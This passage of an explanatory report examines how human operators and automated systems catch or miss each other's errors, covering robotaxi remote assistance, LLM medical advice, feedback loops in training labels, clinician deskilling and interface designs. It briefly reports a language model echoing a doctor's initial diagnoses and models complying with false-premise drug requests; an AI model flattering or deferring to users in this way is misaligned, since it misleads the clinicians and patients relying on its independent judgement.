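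Other violations followed the update. NHTSA opened a recall query on November 6, 2026, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified in its first investigation happened after the remedy was complete. It has not said how many of them involved a helper. The NTSB has added an incident from March 25, 2026, to its own inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

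The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a lack of violations would be. Part of the period fell in the summer holidays, and a violation is cited only if somebody notices it. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on witnesses.

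Koopman, a safety engineer, also roughly estimated that Waymo's cars broke school-bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident that its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. To settle this, an analyst would need to know how often each group meets a stopped bus and how often it passes one illegally.

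As a simpler remedy, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, later asked the company whether it had done so. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo had refused. A pause would have prevented violations from every cause, including wrong answers from helpers, but it would have meant fewer rides for a few hours a day.

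### The assurance that vehicles reject dangerous advice

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, presents findings from the companies' replies. All seven companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from a helper. Zoox, for example, wrote that its robotaxis would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk." The senator's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance.

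The case shows that a vehicle can follow wrong advice and break a safety law, but not that the car would have driven into a child. Waymo says its cars still have to avoid collisions while they receive advice, and the recall report says something similar about cars that passed buses on their own. A car can reject a path because a person is standing in it. But if it is told that a bus's signals are off, it has no evidence to the contrary unless its own cameras have recognised the signals with enough confidence to override the answer.

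The assurance is therefore stronger for obstacles that the sensors can detect than for facts about what a scene means. A law that stops traffic for a school bus is valuable because a child may step out from behind the bus before any driver or sensor can see them. By the time the collision-avoidance software detects the child, the car may be too close to avoid them.

The senator's office also asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed. The table gives the companies' answers about delay and remote driving. The delays are one-way transmission times in milliseconds (ms) and exclude the time a person takes to look at the scene and respond.

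| Company | Typical delay | Worst delay | Can a remote person drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | No |
| Motional | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back | Not given | No |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Not given | No, except for a 2 mph tool it has used only in training |
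| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms | No |

Transmission delay probably did not cause the wrong answer in Austin. The car was stationary, so the agent's view was changing little. The bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove away, so even an image a few seconds old should have shown them. Delay matters much more in teleoperation. The senator's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and says that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

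The concern about licences does not fit the case well either. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with helpers abroad. About half of its agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local licence, not a US one. The agent who answered "No" was in Michigan, so bringing every job back to the United States would not have prevented this error, though foreign staffing may create other risks.

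The number of agents helping Waymo's cars gives a rough idea of how much the cars could depend on them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. The fleet gives over 400,000 rides a week. Having 70 agents always on duty provides 11,760 hours of work a week, which is at most 1.8 minutes per ride on average. The true figure must be lower, because agents also wait between requests and some deal with collisions and the police.

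The companies all declined to disclose how often their helpers intervene, and none gave an error rate, so the number of wrong answers can't be calculated. Even a low error rate could produce many wrong answers in a large fleet. If one Waymo ride in ten needed an answer and agents were wrong once in 1,000 answers, they would give about 40 wrong answers a week. Most of these would probably do no harm, but some could, such as a wrong answer about a school bus.

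In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that its policies and practices followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. The audit is useful evidence about training and supervision, but it does not measure how often agents are wrong or how often the cars reject a wrong answer, the two figures needed to test the assurance.

### A red light in San Francisco

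An earlier incident suggests that Waymo's cars could also follow a wrong command. In January 2024, a Waymo car was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when it started to move forward. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6981* (2024), a copy of Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the car entered the junction, detected a moped coming from the side and braked. The moped's rider braked too, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car. They did not touch, and the filing lists no injuries.

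The car reportedly moved because a remote helper had mistakenly told it to go. If so, its check for a basic traffic rule failed, because it followed a command that contradicted a traffic light its own cameras are meant to read. Its check for obstacles did work, and it stopped for the moped, as the companies' assurance suggested it would, but a person still fell.

Waymo's filing does not mention a helper, and its field for the type of driver or operator contains "None". A reader who searched only the public filings would have missed the helper's role in San Francisco and could miss similar involvement in other cases. This weakens some of the companies' answers to Markey, who had asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. May Mobility and Zoox referred the senator to the reports they file with NHTSA. Waymo withheld its incident records as confidential business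 information, and Motional said it had had no such event.

### Three crashes with a remote driver

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its vehicles on public roads as a last resort. According to Tesla's reply, a remote operator can take over only when the vehicle is stopped or nearly stopped, and the system then limits the speed to 10 mph. Remote driving is meant to move a stuck vehicle without waiting for someone to reach it.

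Tesla has reported three crashes with a remote person at the controls, which Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* brings together:

- In July 2025, a Tesla would not move forward, and the safety monitor in the car asked for support. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, a safety monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. The remote operator drove straight on and scraped a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, according to Tesla's filing, which Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026) reproduces.
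- In May 2026, a Tesla had stopped on a dead-end road in Houston. The remote operator took it onto a grassy slope while trying to get it out and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

These are errors of direct control. No software had to check whether the operator was right, and the main protection was the speed limit. The limit seems to have worked as intended, because all three crashes happened below 10 mph. A car at 35 mph has about 12 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 10 mph.

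Tesla has not explained why the operators hit these objects. A remote driver sees only what the cameras transmit, after a slight delay, and cannot feel the car climb a kerb. At 9 mph, a car travels about 4 feet during a 300 ms delay. Any of these limitations could have contributed, as could an ordinary misjudgement that the operator would also have made from the driver's seat.

Crash reports contain only crashes, so every remote intervention in them would have ended in a collision however safe remote driving was. Electrek nevertheless finds this pattern revealing. Three crashes would be alarming in 30 interventions but might not be in 30,000, and Tesla has not disclosed the total. The filings are also inconsistent about who was driving. Tesla entered "None" as the operator type in the January report and first recorded a remote operator in the Houston report.

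### Language models with incomplete or false input

People who ask a large language model for medical advice supply the facts it works from. A patient may leave out an important symptom because nobody has told them it matters. The model's answer may then be reasonable for the symptoms described but wrong for the patient.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared models working alone with members of the public using the same models. Each of the 1,298 participants received a written medical scenario and had to identify a likely condition and decide what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024, or to a control group that could use any source.

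| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

Participants with access to a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models contained enough information to identify most of the conditions, but much of it did not appear in the participants' final answers.

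Incomplete descriptions can explain only part of this loss. A model may also fail to ask a follow-up question, or a participant may not recognise the right suggestion among several others. Even perfect descriptions from the participants would not have been enough, because the models still chose the wrong course of action more than four times in ten when working alone from the scenarios (second row).

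A smaller trial had a much better result with users who had medical training. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports on 68 medical students, half of whom could use a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were.

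The students may have known which findings to give the model and how to judge its answer. But the two studies also differ in their cases and tasks, so the contrast does not prove that training made the difference. A direct test would have laypeople and students use the same model on the same cases, and record which facts each group gave it.

Other experiments put a false statement into the input on purpose. In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues gave six language models 300 short patient descriptions, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or disease that does not exist. The models accepted the detail and elaborated on it in 66% of outputs on average. An instruction designed to reduce such errors lowered the average to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%.

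These percentages measure how often a model repeats a falsehood, not whether a patient would come to harm. The task is also easier in one respect than catching a real typing error, because a model with enough medical knowledge could notice that a disease does not exist. If a nurse types a potassium level of 7.5 instead of 5.7, the model cannot detect the error from general knowledge alone, because both values occur in real patients. It would have to compare the value with earlier results or ask the nurse to confirm it.

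A language model can act on a false premise even when it can correctly recall the facts that contradict it. In 2025, Shan Chen and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* on requests that treated a brand-name drug and its generic version as different medicines. One request was to warn people off the brand and recommend the generic instead, although the two contain the same drug. The researchers used drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match correctly, but versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3 still complied, in up to 100% of cases for some models. They refused more often when the prompt allowed them to refuse and reminded them to recall the facts first.

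The models named above all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better, so the results are more useful as evidence of how the errors arise than as estimates of how often they happen today. A model made to challenge user input more often will sometimes challenge true details, and users may come to dismiss its challenges as they do false alarms.

### Why some components could have caught the error

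A component can catch an operator's mistake only if it has evidence besides the operator's input and gives that evidence enough weight. The cases differ in whether the component has such evidence and in how much weight it gives it.

| Case | What the person supplied | What could have exposed the error | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin school bus | A wrong fact | The car's own view of the lights and stop arms | Illegal pass, no crash |
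| San Francisco red light | Reportedly a wrong command | The car's own view of the traffic light | Moped rider fell, no contact |
| Tesla remote driving | Direct control | Obstacle detection, if it could override the driver | Three low-speed crashes |
| Public using chatbots | Often an incomplete description | Follow-up questions | No better than other sources |
| Invented medical details | A false fact | The model's medical knowledge | Models often elaborated on it |
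| Requests about equivalent drugs | A false premise | The model's knowledge that the drugs are the same | Some models always complied |

In the drug experiment, the model already had the fact it needed, so more medical knowledge would have helped little. It needed permission and a reason to disagree. The Austin car's situation may have been different. The car had enough evidence to stop but evidently not enough to be sure, and nobody outside the investigation knows what probability its software assigned to the signals being active. If that probability was close to 100%, the software gave the agent's answer too much weight. If it was around 50%, following the answer was more reasonable, and the main failure was the agent's.

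How readily a component accepts an answer should also depend on how much harm would follow if the answer were wrong. If the agent in Austin had wrongly answered "Yes", the car would have waited, perhaps for a minute, until the bus moved off. The agent's wrong "No" exposed children to a passing car. A car could therefore require stronger evidence to accept a "No" to this question than to accept a "Yes".

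However, waiting can sometimes cause harm. A car that distrusts every answer, or asks for a second opinion each time, may block an ambulance. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* describes how Waymo's cars appeared to stop in junctions and traffic lanes during a power cut in San Francisco. Smith argues that what a vehicle does while it waits for a helper is central to whether it can properly count as driverless.

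## Slow effects: mistakes in training data and loss of operator skill

The joint error formula treats *e* and *m* as fixed, but both can change over months or years as operators lose skill and their mistakes enter the component's training data. Research has mostly looked at shorter periods. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that they usually measured short-term task performance.

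### How an accepted error becomes a label

A label is the answer that a training example gives as correct. Developers can pay specialists to label cases, but daily work produces labels much more cheaply:

1. The component gives an output, such as "no tumour".
2. The operator accepts or corrects it.
3. The system stores the final decision as the right answer for that case.
4. Developers train the next version on the stored cases, and may test it on them too.

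If the operator accepts a wrong output, often through automation bias, it enters the records looking exactly like a confirmed right answer.

Suppose a component handles 10,000 cases and gets 1,000 wrong. Operators accept 600 of these errors, correct the other 400 and never overturn a correct output. The records then contain 600 wrong labels, or 6% of the total, and all of them match the component's outputs. A developer who compares the outputs with the records will find 400 disagreements and conclude that the component is 96% accurate, when it is 90% accurate.

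In the notation of the joint error formula, the apparent accuracy is 1 − *e*(1 − *m*), which rises both when the component improves and when operators catch fewer errors. If operators accepted 80% of the errors instead of 60%, the same component would appear 98% accurate. At 60%, a flawless replacement would disagree with the 600 wrong labels and score only 94%, so the developer might reject it and keep the old version.

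Training on these records can still help, because the 400 corrections fix real errors. A new version that reproduced the records exactly would be wrong in 6% of these cases instead of 10%. But its remaining errors would be the ones operators had accepted before. If operators accepted these again, *m* would be 100%, and the final decisions would be wrong as often as before. Real training does not reproduce the records exactly, but it can also remove the errors operators were catching and leave the ones they miss.

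### Simulated updates in intensive care

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this loop with a model that predicted death, using the records of 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. In this setting, a false alarm can cause the death it predicts, because doctors who believe that a patient is dying may switch from treatment to palliative care. The next version of the model is then trained on data in which the alarm looks correct. To imitate this, the researchers changed a patient's label from "survived" to "died" whenever the model raised a false alarm and the simulated clinician trusted it.

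The researchers initially set the model to raise false alarms for 20% of surviving patients. When clinicians always trusted the model, that rate kept rising as the researchers updated it. In one test, the AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed stable. The model still ranked patients in roughly the right order but predicted that more and more of them would die. A developer who monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem.

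Updating normally keeps a model from going out of date. A model updated every year did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and then left alone when the labels were clean, but it did worse when they were corrupted. Retraining on only the past year's data was among the worst methods, although it can suit a hospital whose patients and equipment are changing. Keeping the original training data slowed the damage from corrupted labels.

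Clinicians who trusted the model less also slowed it considerably. The clinicians' own false-alarm rate, which the researchers varied from 1% to 20%, mattered much less than the model's.

*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) tested what makes the loop worse by comparing two models that initially let the same number of false alarms into the labels. One raised false alarms for 20% of survivors, but half of these were corrected at random. The other raised them for 10%, with no corrections. The model with corrections deteriorated considerably less. Real operators may help less than this because they tend to miss hard cases rather than random ones.

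The researchers used two other datasets to test three methods for finding wrong labels afterwards. All three did poorly on the income data and no better than chance on the credit-risk data. On the intensive-care data, the most effective remedy was to discard every new case in which the model had predicted death, including those it had predicted correctly.

Both papers describe simulations, and many of the tests assume the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a label. The simulations show how the loop can work but don't measure how fast it runs in any hospital.

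Retraining can also go wrong when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a component correctly warns that 100 patients will develop sepsis, and early treatment prevents it in 60 of them. The records then show 60 patients with alarming signs who stayed well, and the next version may learn that those signs are harmless. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes how replacing a risk score that already guides treatment can produce inaccurate probabilities for this reason. Later simulations by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine and the University of Michigan found that models can be "victims of their own success", according to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*

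### Learning from interventions

Developers of robots and automated vehicles can learn from the moments when a person takes over. A takeover suggests that the machine was about to err, and the person's actions show what it could have done instead. A driver who does nothing is harder to interpret, because they may approve of the car's driving or may be looking at a phone. Neither driver in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes intervened. If the stopped vehicles had been a few feet to one side, the same inattention would have been recorded as two uneventful trips.

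Takeovers can also be misleading, since a driver may brake only to leave the highway. A developer therefore needs to know why the driver acted and whether they were watching, but a record of steering and braking does not contain this information.

*Predictive Maintenance in Building Facilities* describes a similar loop for a model that predicts equipment faults. The building's staff report false alerts and missed faults, and a specialist examines the errors before updating the model. The specialist can then reject mistaken reports, but staff can report only the missed faults they eventually notice. For vehicles and robots, there seem to be no published figures on how often mistaken interventions, or mistaken failures to intervene, corrupt a model's training.

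### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong labels can also distort a study of whether a component helps its operators. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 high-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI system. The system had been trained on labels from the same public collection as the test images. It raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, as measured against the collection's labels.

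One radiologist and two radiology trainees then graded the images independently and classed 23 of the 50 as doubtful. Most of the apparent gain came from these images, where the AI had moved students' answers towards the collection's labels. When the researchers counted the doubtful images as all healthy or all diseased, the gain was no longer statistically significant.

On the 27 clear images, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis. A more sensitive comparison of each student's answers before and after seeing the AI's output showed a small gain, as students corrected 61 wrong answers and changed 40 right answers to wrong ones.

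The new labels also changed which students counted as misled. Two of the knees were labelled healthy in the collection, and the AI classified them as healthy too, but the panel found disease. Students had agreed with the AI on these images 51 times, and the new labels changed those answers from correct decisions to accepted errors. On three other images, 101 answers changed the other way. Wrong test labels can therefore make *m* look too low or too high.

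The panel was not clearly more reliable than the collection. Its members' agreement on the five-grade scale was only 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude that the AI's apparent benefit depends on which labels are used, but they do not determine which labels are right.

### Keeping labels independent of the component

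The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of cases without seeing the component's output. In the 10,000-case example, labeling 500 cases this way would give an estimated accuracy of about 90%, give or take 3 percentage points, clearly below the apparent 96%. This assumes the readers are right, so difficult cases need several readers and a category for those they can't settle.

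The sample has to include cases in which the operator agreed with the component, because a review of disagreements alone would find none of the 600 accepted errors. For systems that label easy cases automatically and send difficult ones to clinicians, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly recommends including the automatic labels in random audits and recording the source of every label. If a company claims that its automatic labels are as good as clinicians', the paper proposes training two otherwise identical models, one on each kind of label, and comparing them.

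Records should also include the component's version, its output and whether the operator saw that output before forming a view. Adam and colleagues suggest taking a random sample of patients and recording the clinician's opinion just before and just after the clinician sees the prediction. A change of opinion shows that the component influenced that decision, and developers can exclude from the training data any cases where its predictions seem unreliable.

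Some labelling systems make this impossible by always showing the component's answer first. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a system for diabetic eye disease in which experts always start from the AI's marks. They can delete marks with a keyboard shortcut, and two clinicians must review flagged cases, but nobody has properly studied how often experts confirm false marks.

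Routine data can contain a warning sign even without independent labels. *ESR Essentials*, guidance for radiologists who outline organs and tumours on scans, advises comparing the AI's measured accuracy with the time radiologists spend adjusting its outlines. If an unchanged model appears to become more accurate while adjustment time falls, the radiologists may be accepting more of its errors. Easier scans could produce the same pattern, so it is only a reason to investigate.

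### Colonoscopy without AI in Poland

The best-known evidence that operators lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting growths in late 2021. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

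The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the AI. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

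The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes that winter could have contributed to the effect. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect.

Workload is a more serious concern, because tired or hurried doctors could have found fewer adenomas for reasons unrelated to AI. There were 795 examinations in the study's first period and 1,382 in the second (648 without AI and 734 with it). That is a rise of 74%, even without the 100 examinations left out at each centre, and the second period was only slightly longer on average.

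The fall may also reflect a change in habits more than a loss of skill, since three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) point to an earlier eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was marking growths. If doctors got used to waiting for the marks, they might search less actively on days without AI. The result would be the same for the patient, but a habit may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

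In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors who rely on AI to find growths may concentrate on other things, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong, and they recommend separate audits of performance with and without AI. The Polish data cannot show whether doctors had become better at anything else.

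Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating. They also pointed out that loss of skill could make randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients with AI and, after getting used to it, in 22% without it. A trial would show a gain of 8 percentage points, but if the same doctors had found adenomas in 28% of patients before they used AI, the real gain would be only 2 points.

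### A contrary result from Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. One of the researchers, Yuichi Mori, had also worked on the Polish study. The table compares the two studies' results for examinations done without AI. An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of finding a growth in the later period.

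| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp of at least 5 mm | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Later measurement | While AI was in use on other days | After removal of the AI | After removal of the AI |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
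| Later rate without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Neither Norwegian group's rate changed significantly. The less experienced doctors' raw rate rose, but doctors in that group with higher rates did more of the examinations in the last phase. The odds ratio, which adjusts for differences between doctors, is close to 1. The interval for experienced doctors narrowly excludes a lasting effect as large as the Polish one, but doesn't exclude a smaller one.

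The two results are compatible if the effect is temporary. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that it may appear while doctors are using AI in other examinations and fade after the AI is removed. The studies also used different AI products, and a measure limited to larger polyps would miss a decline in finding small adenomas. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their examinations in the last phase took place on average about 17 months after those in the first, so normal improvement could have hidden a loss.

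Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, though the experience doctors gained in that time could again have hidden a loss of skill. Overall, the evidence makes a large, lasting loss seem unlikely for these doctors, but it does not establish what happens over years of continuous use. A better test would randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, then regularly measure both groups' detection without it.

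### How the two processes could reinforce each other

An operator who loses skill will probably accept more of the component's errors. If acceptance in the 10,000-case example rose from 60% to 80%, the records would contain 800 wrong labels instead of 600, and only 200 corrections for the next version to learn from. The share of wrong final decisions would rise from 6% to 8%, but the component's apparent accuracy would rise from 96% to 98%. A manager who saw only the apparent accuracy might decide that operators could check less, which would give them even less practice.

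*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that the person supervising a system may gradually become less able to catch its errors, but does not measure this. No published study appears to have followed both processes in the same system. The closest is the 2020 simulation by Adam and colleagues, which varied both the clinicians' trust and their error rate, but the simulated clinicians never lost skill from using the model. In one version their trust fell as the model got worse, whereas in the cycle described here the records would make a poor model look better and encourage more trust.

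A hospital could measure both processes with the same random sample of cases. Each year, its ordinary operators would read the sample without the component, and an independent panel would then decide the right answers. The hospital could compare both the operators' and the component's readings with the panel's answers to see whether the operators' unaided skill was changing and whether the component was really improving.

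## Interfaces and procedures that help operators catch errors

A designer can change when operators see the component's answer, what information comes with it and which cases they have to judge. These changes can lower the conditional miss rate, *m*, without making operators more skilled. They can also take time and raise *o*, the share of correct outputs that operators overturn, so a good trial measures *m*, *o* and the time taken.

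### Deciding before seeing the answer

An operator who sees the component's answer first may look mainly for evidence that fits it. Cognitive forcing means using measures that make people think before they accept an answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. Operators can record their own answer before the component's appears. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, so the operator has a reason to look again.

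Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar measures on 199 online participants. The participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under cognitive forcing, participants had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table covers the choice of ingredient to remove.

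| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Right over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing lowered *m* from 92% to 73%, but people with no AI got only 51% of the same questions wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also made participants reject some correct suggestions. The averages imply that their accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. If so, forcing would improve accuracy on this task only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This threshold is very rough because it depends on two nearly equal overall averages.

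Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When they also had to choose the best replacement, only those who enjoy demanding mental work clearly benefited from forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a later experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first. Both groups then received a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed.

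Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who made their own decision before seeing it scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using only conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first. Deciding first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among doctors who followed the instructions.

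The researchers did not plant any errors, so the scores combine the effects of right and wrong advice and do not measure *m*. Seeing the AI's answer first may help more when the AI is usually right and do more harm when it is wrong.

The trial also exposed a flaw in the decide-first procedure. The doctors typed their answers into the conversation where the AI then analysed the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but 3% of the time when the AI did. If the AI has adapted its answer to the doctor's, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. A designer can avoid this by having the component finish its analysis before it receives the operator's answer.

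### Explanations

Some components also show a reason for their answer, such as an outline around the suspicious part of an image. An explanation can lower *m* if it lets the operator find a mistake with less work than solving the case from scratch. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they saved work in this way.

A box around a suspected blood clot makes the finding easier to check, because the radiologist can look at one spot instead of the whole scan. But if the component finds no clot, it has nothing to outline, and the radiologist still has to read the whole scan. Explanations like this are therefore more useful against commission errors than against omission errors.

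Explanations can also make people more likely to accept a wrong output. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely study each explanation because it takes effort. They form a general impression of the system's competence, which the mere presence of explanations can improve. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that users may take a language model's polished writing as a sign of reliability, and a model can also write a polished justification for a wrong diagnosis.

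In the meal experiment, people who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately did far worse on cases the AI got wrong than people with no AI. But no group saw suggestions without explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the explanations.

Designers can make reasoning easier to check by breaking it into parts. *AI Watchdog* describes a tool that divided data-analysis tasks into goals and assumptions that users could edit. The tool made users better at verifying the results. The user has to read and check each part, so this approach suits slow decisions better than emergencies.

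### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure can help operators decide which outputs to check. Suppose a component makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and half of them fall among the 500 outputs with the lowest confidence. One in five of those 500 outputs is wrong, compared with about one in 95 of the rest. But an operator who relies on the confidence figure may stop checking the rest, which contain the other 100 errors.

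The confidence figure shown to operators has to be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the outputs shown with 90% confidence are right. If only 70% are right, operators who believe the display will check too little. Developers can test calibration by grouping past outputs by confidence and counting the errors in each group. They need many cases to test the highest confidence levels, since 300 outputs with a true accuracy of 99% would contain only about three errors. They also have to repeat the test when conditions change, because a new scanner, for example, can make the component less accurate without lowering the confidence it reports.

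A calibrated confidence figure helps operators catch errors only if it varies enough between outputs. A component that is right 98% of the time and shows 98% for every output is perfectly calibrated, but its display cannot help operators tell which 2% of outputs are wrong.

One version of the meal experiment added a statement of the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, but participants did not do significantly better than with the explanation alone. Ibrahim and colleagues report that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for language models than for older predictive models.

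### The 2026 trial of warning cues

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence display on doctors in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomly assigned 72 physicians trained in using AI to two groups. Everyone diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained clinically significant errors that the researchers had planted. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two warning cues:

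- A figure for ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test questions reminded physicians that it makes mistakes.
- A rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour, indicated how much to trust that particular answer.

According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the software set the light's colour by averaging confidence ratings for the recommendation from three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. With a benchmark accuracy of 90%, for example, ratings of 70%, 80% and 90% would average 80% and produce a red light.

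Reviewers scored the answers much as in the team's 2025 trial. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is substantial compared with the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in physicians' scores in the earlier trial, although the two trials had different participants and AI models.

This result is also an average over all six cases. If the cues made no difference on the three correct recommendations, they raised scores on the faulty ones by about 15 points. The gain on the faulty cases was larger if red or orange lights also led physicians to reject some correct advice, but then *o* rose too. Separate scores for the correct and faulty recommendations would show which happened. The same physicians saw both cues, so the trial also cannot show which cue helped.

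How the physicians used the colours also matters. They may have examined red-lit advice more carefully, or assumed it was wrong. Either would help when the rating is right, but in the second case *m* depends on how often the rating models miss an error.

Those models may miss more errors in practice than in the trial. Researchers wrote the faulty advice on purpose, so it might be easy for another model to recognise. Errors that ChatGPT makes on its own are more likely to get past the rating models, especially GPT-5.1, which belongs to the same model family as the adviser. An orange or even a green light could then make such an error more convincing. A follow-up trial should therefore use the adviser's own errors.

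### Handing difficult cases to a person

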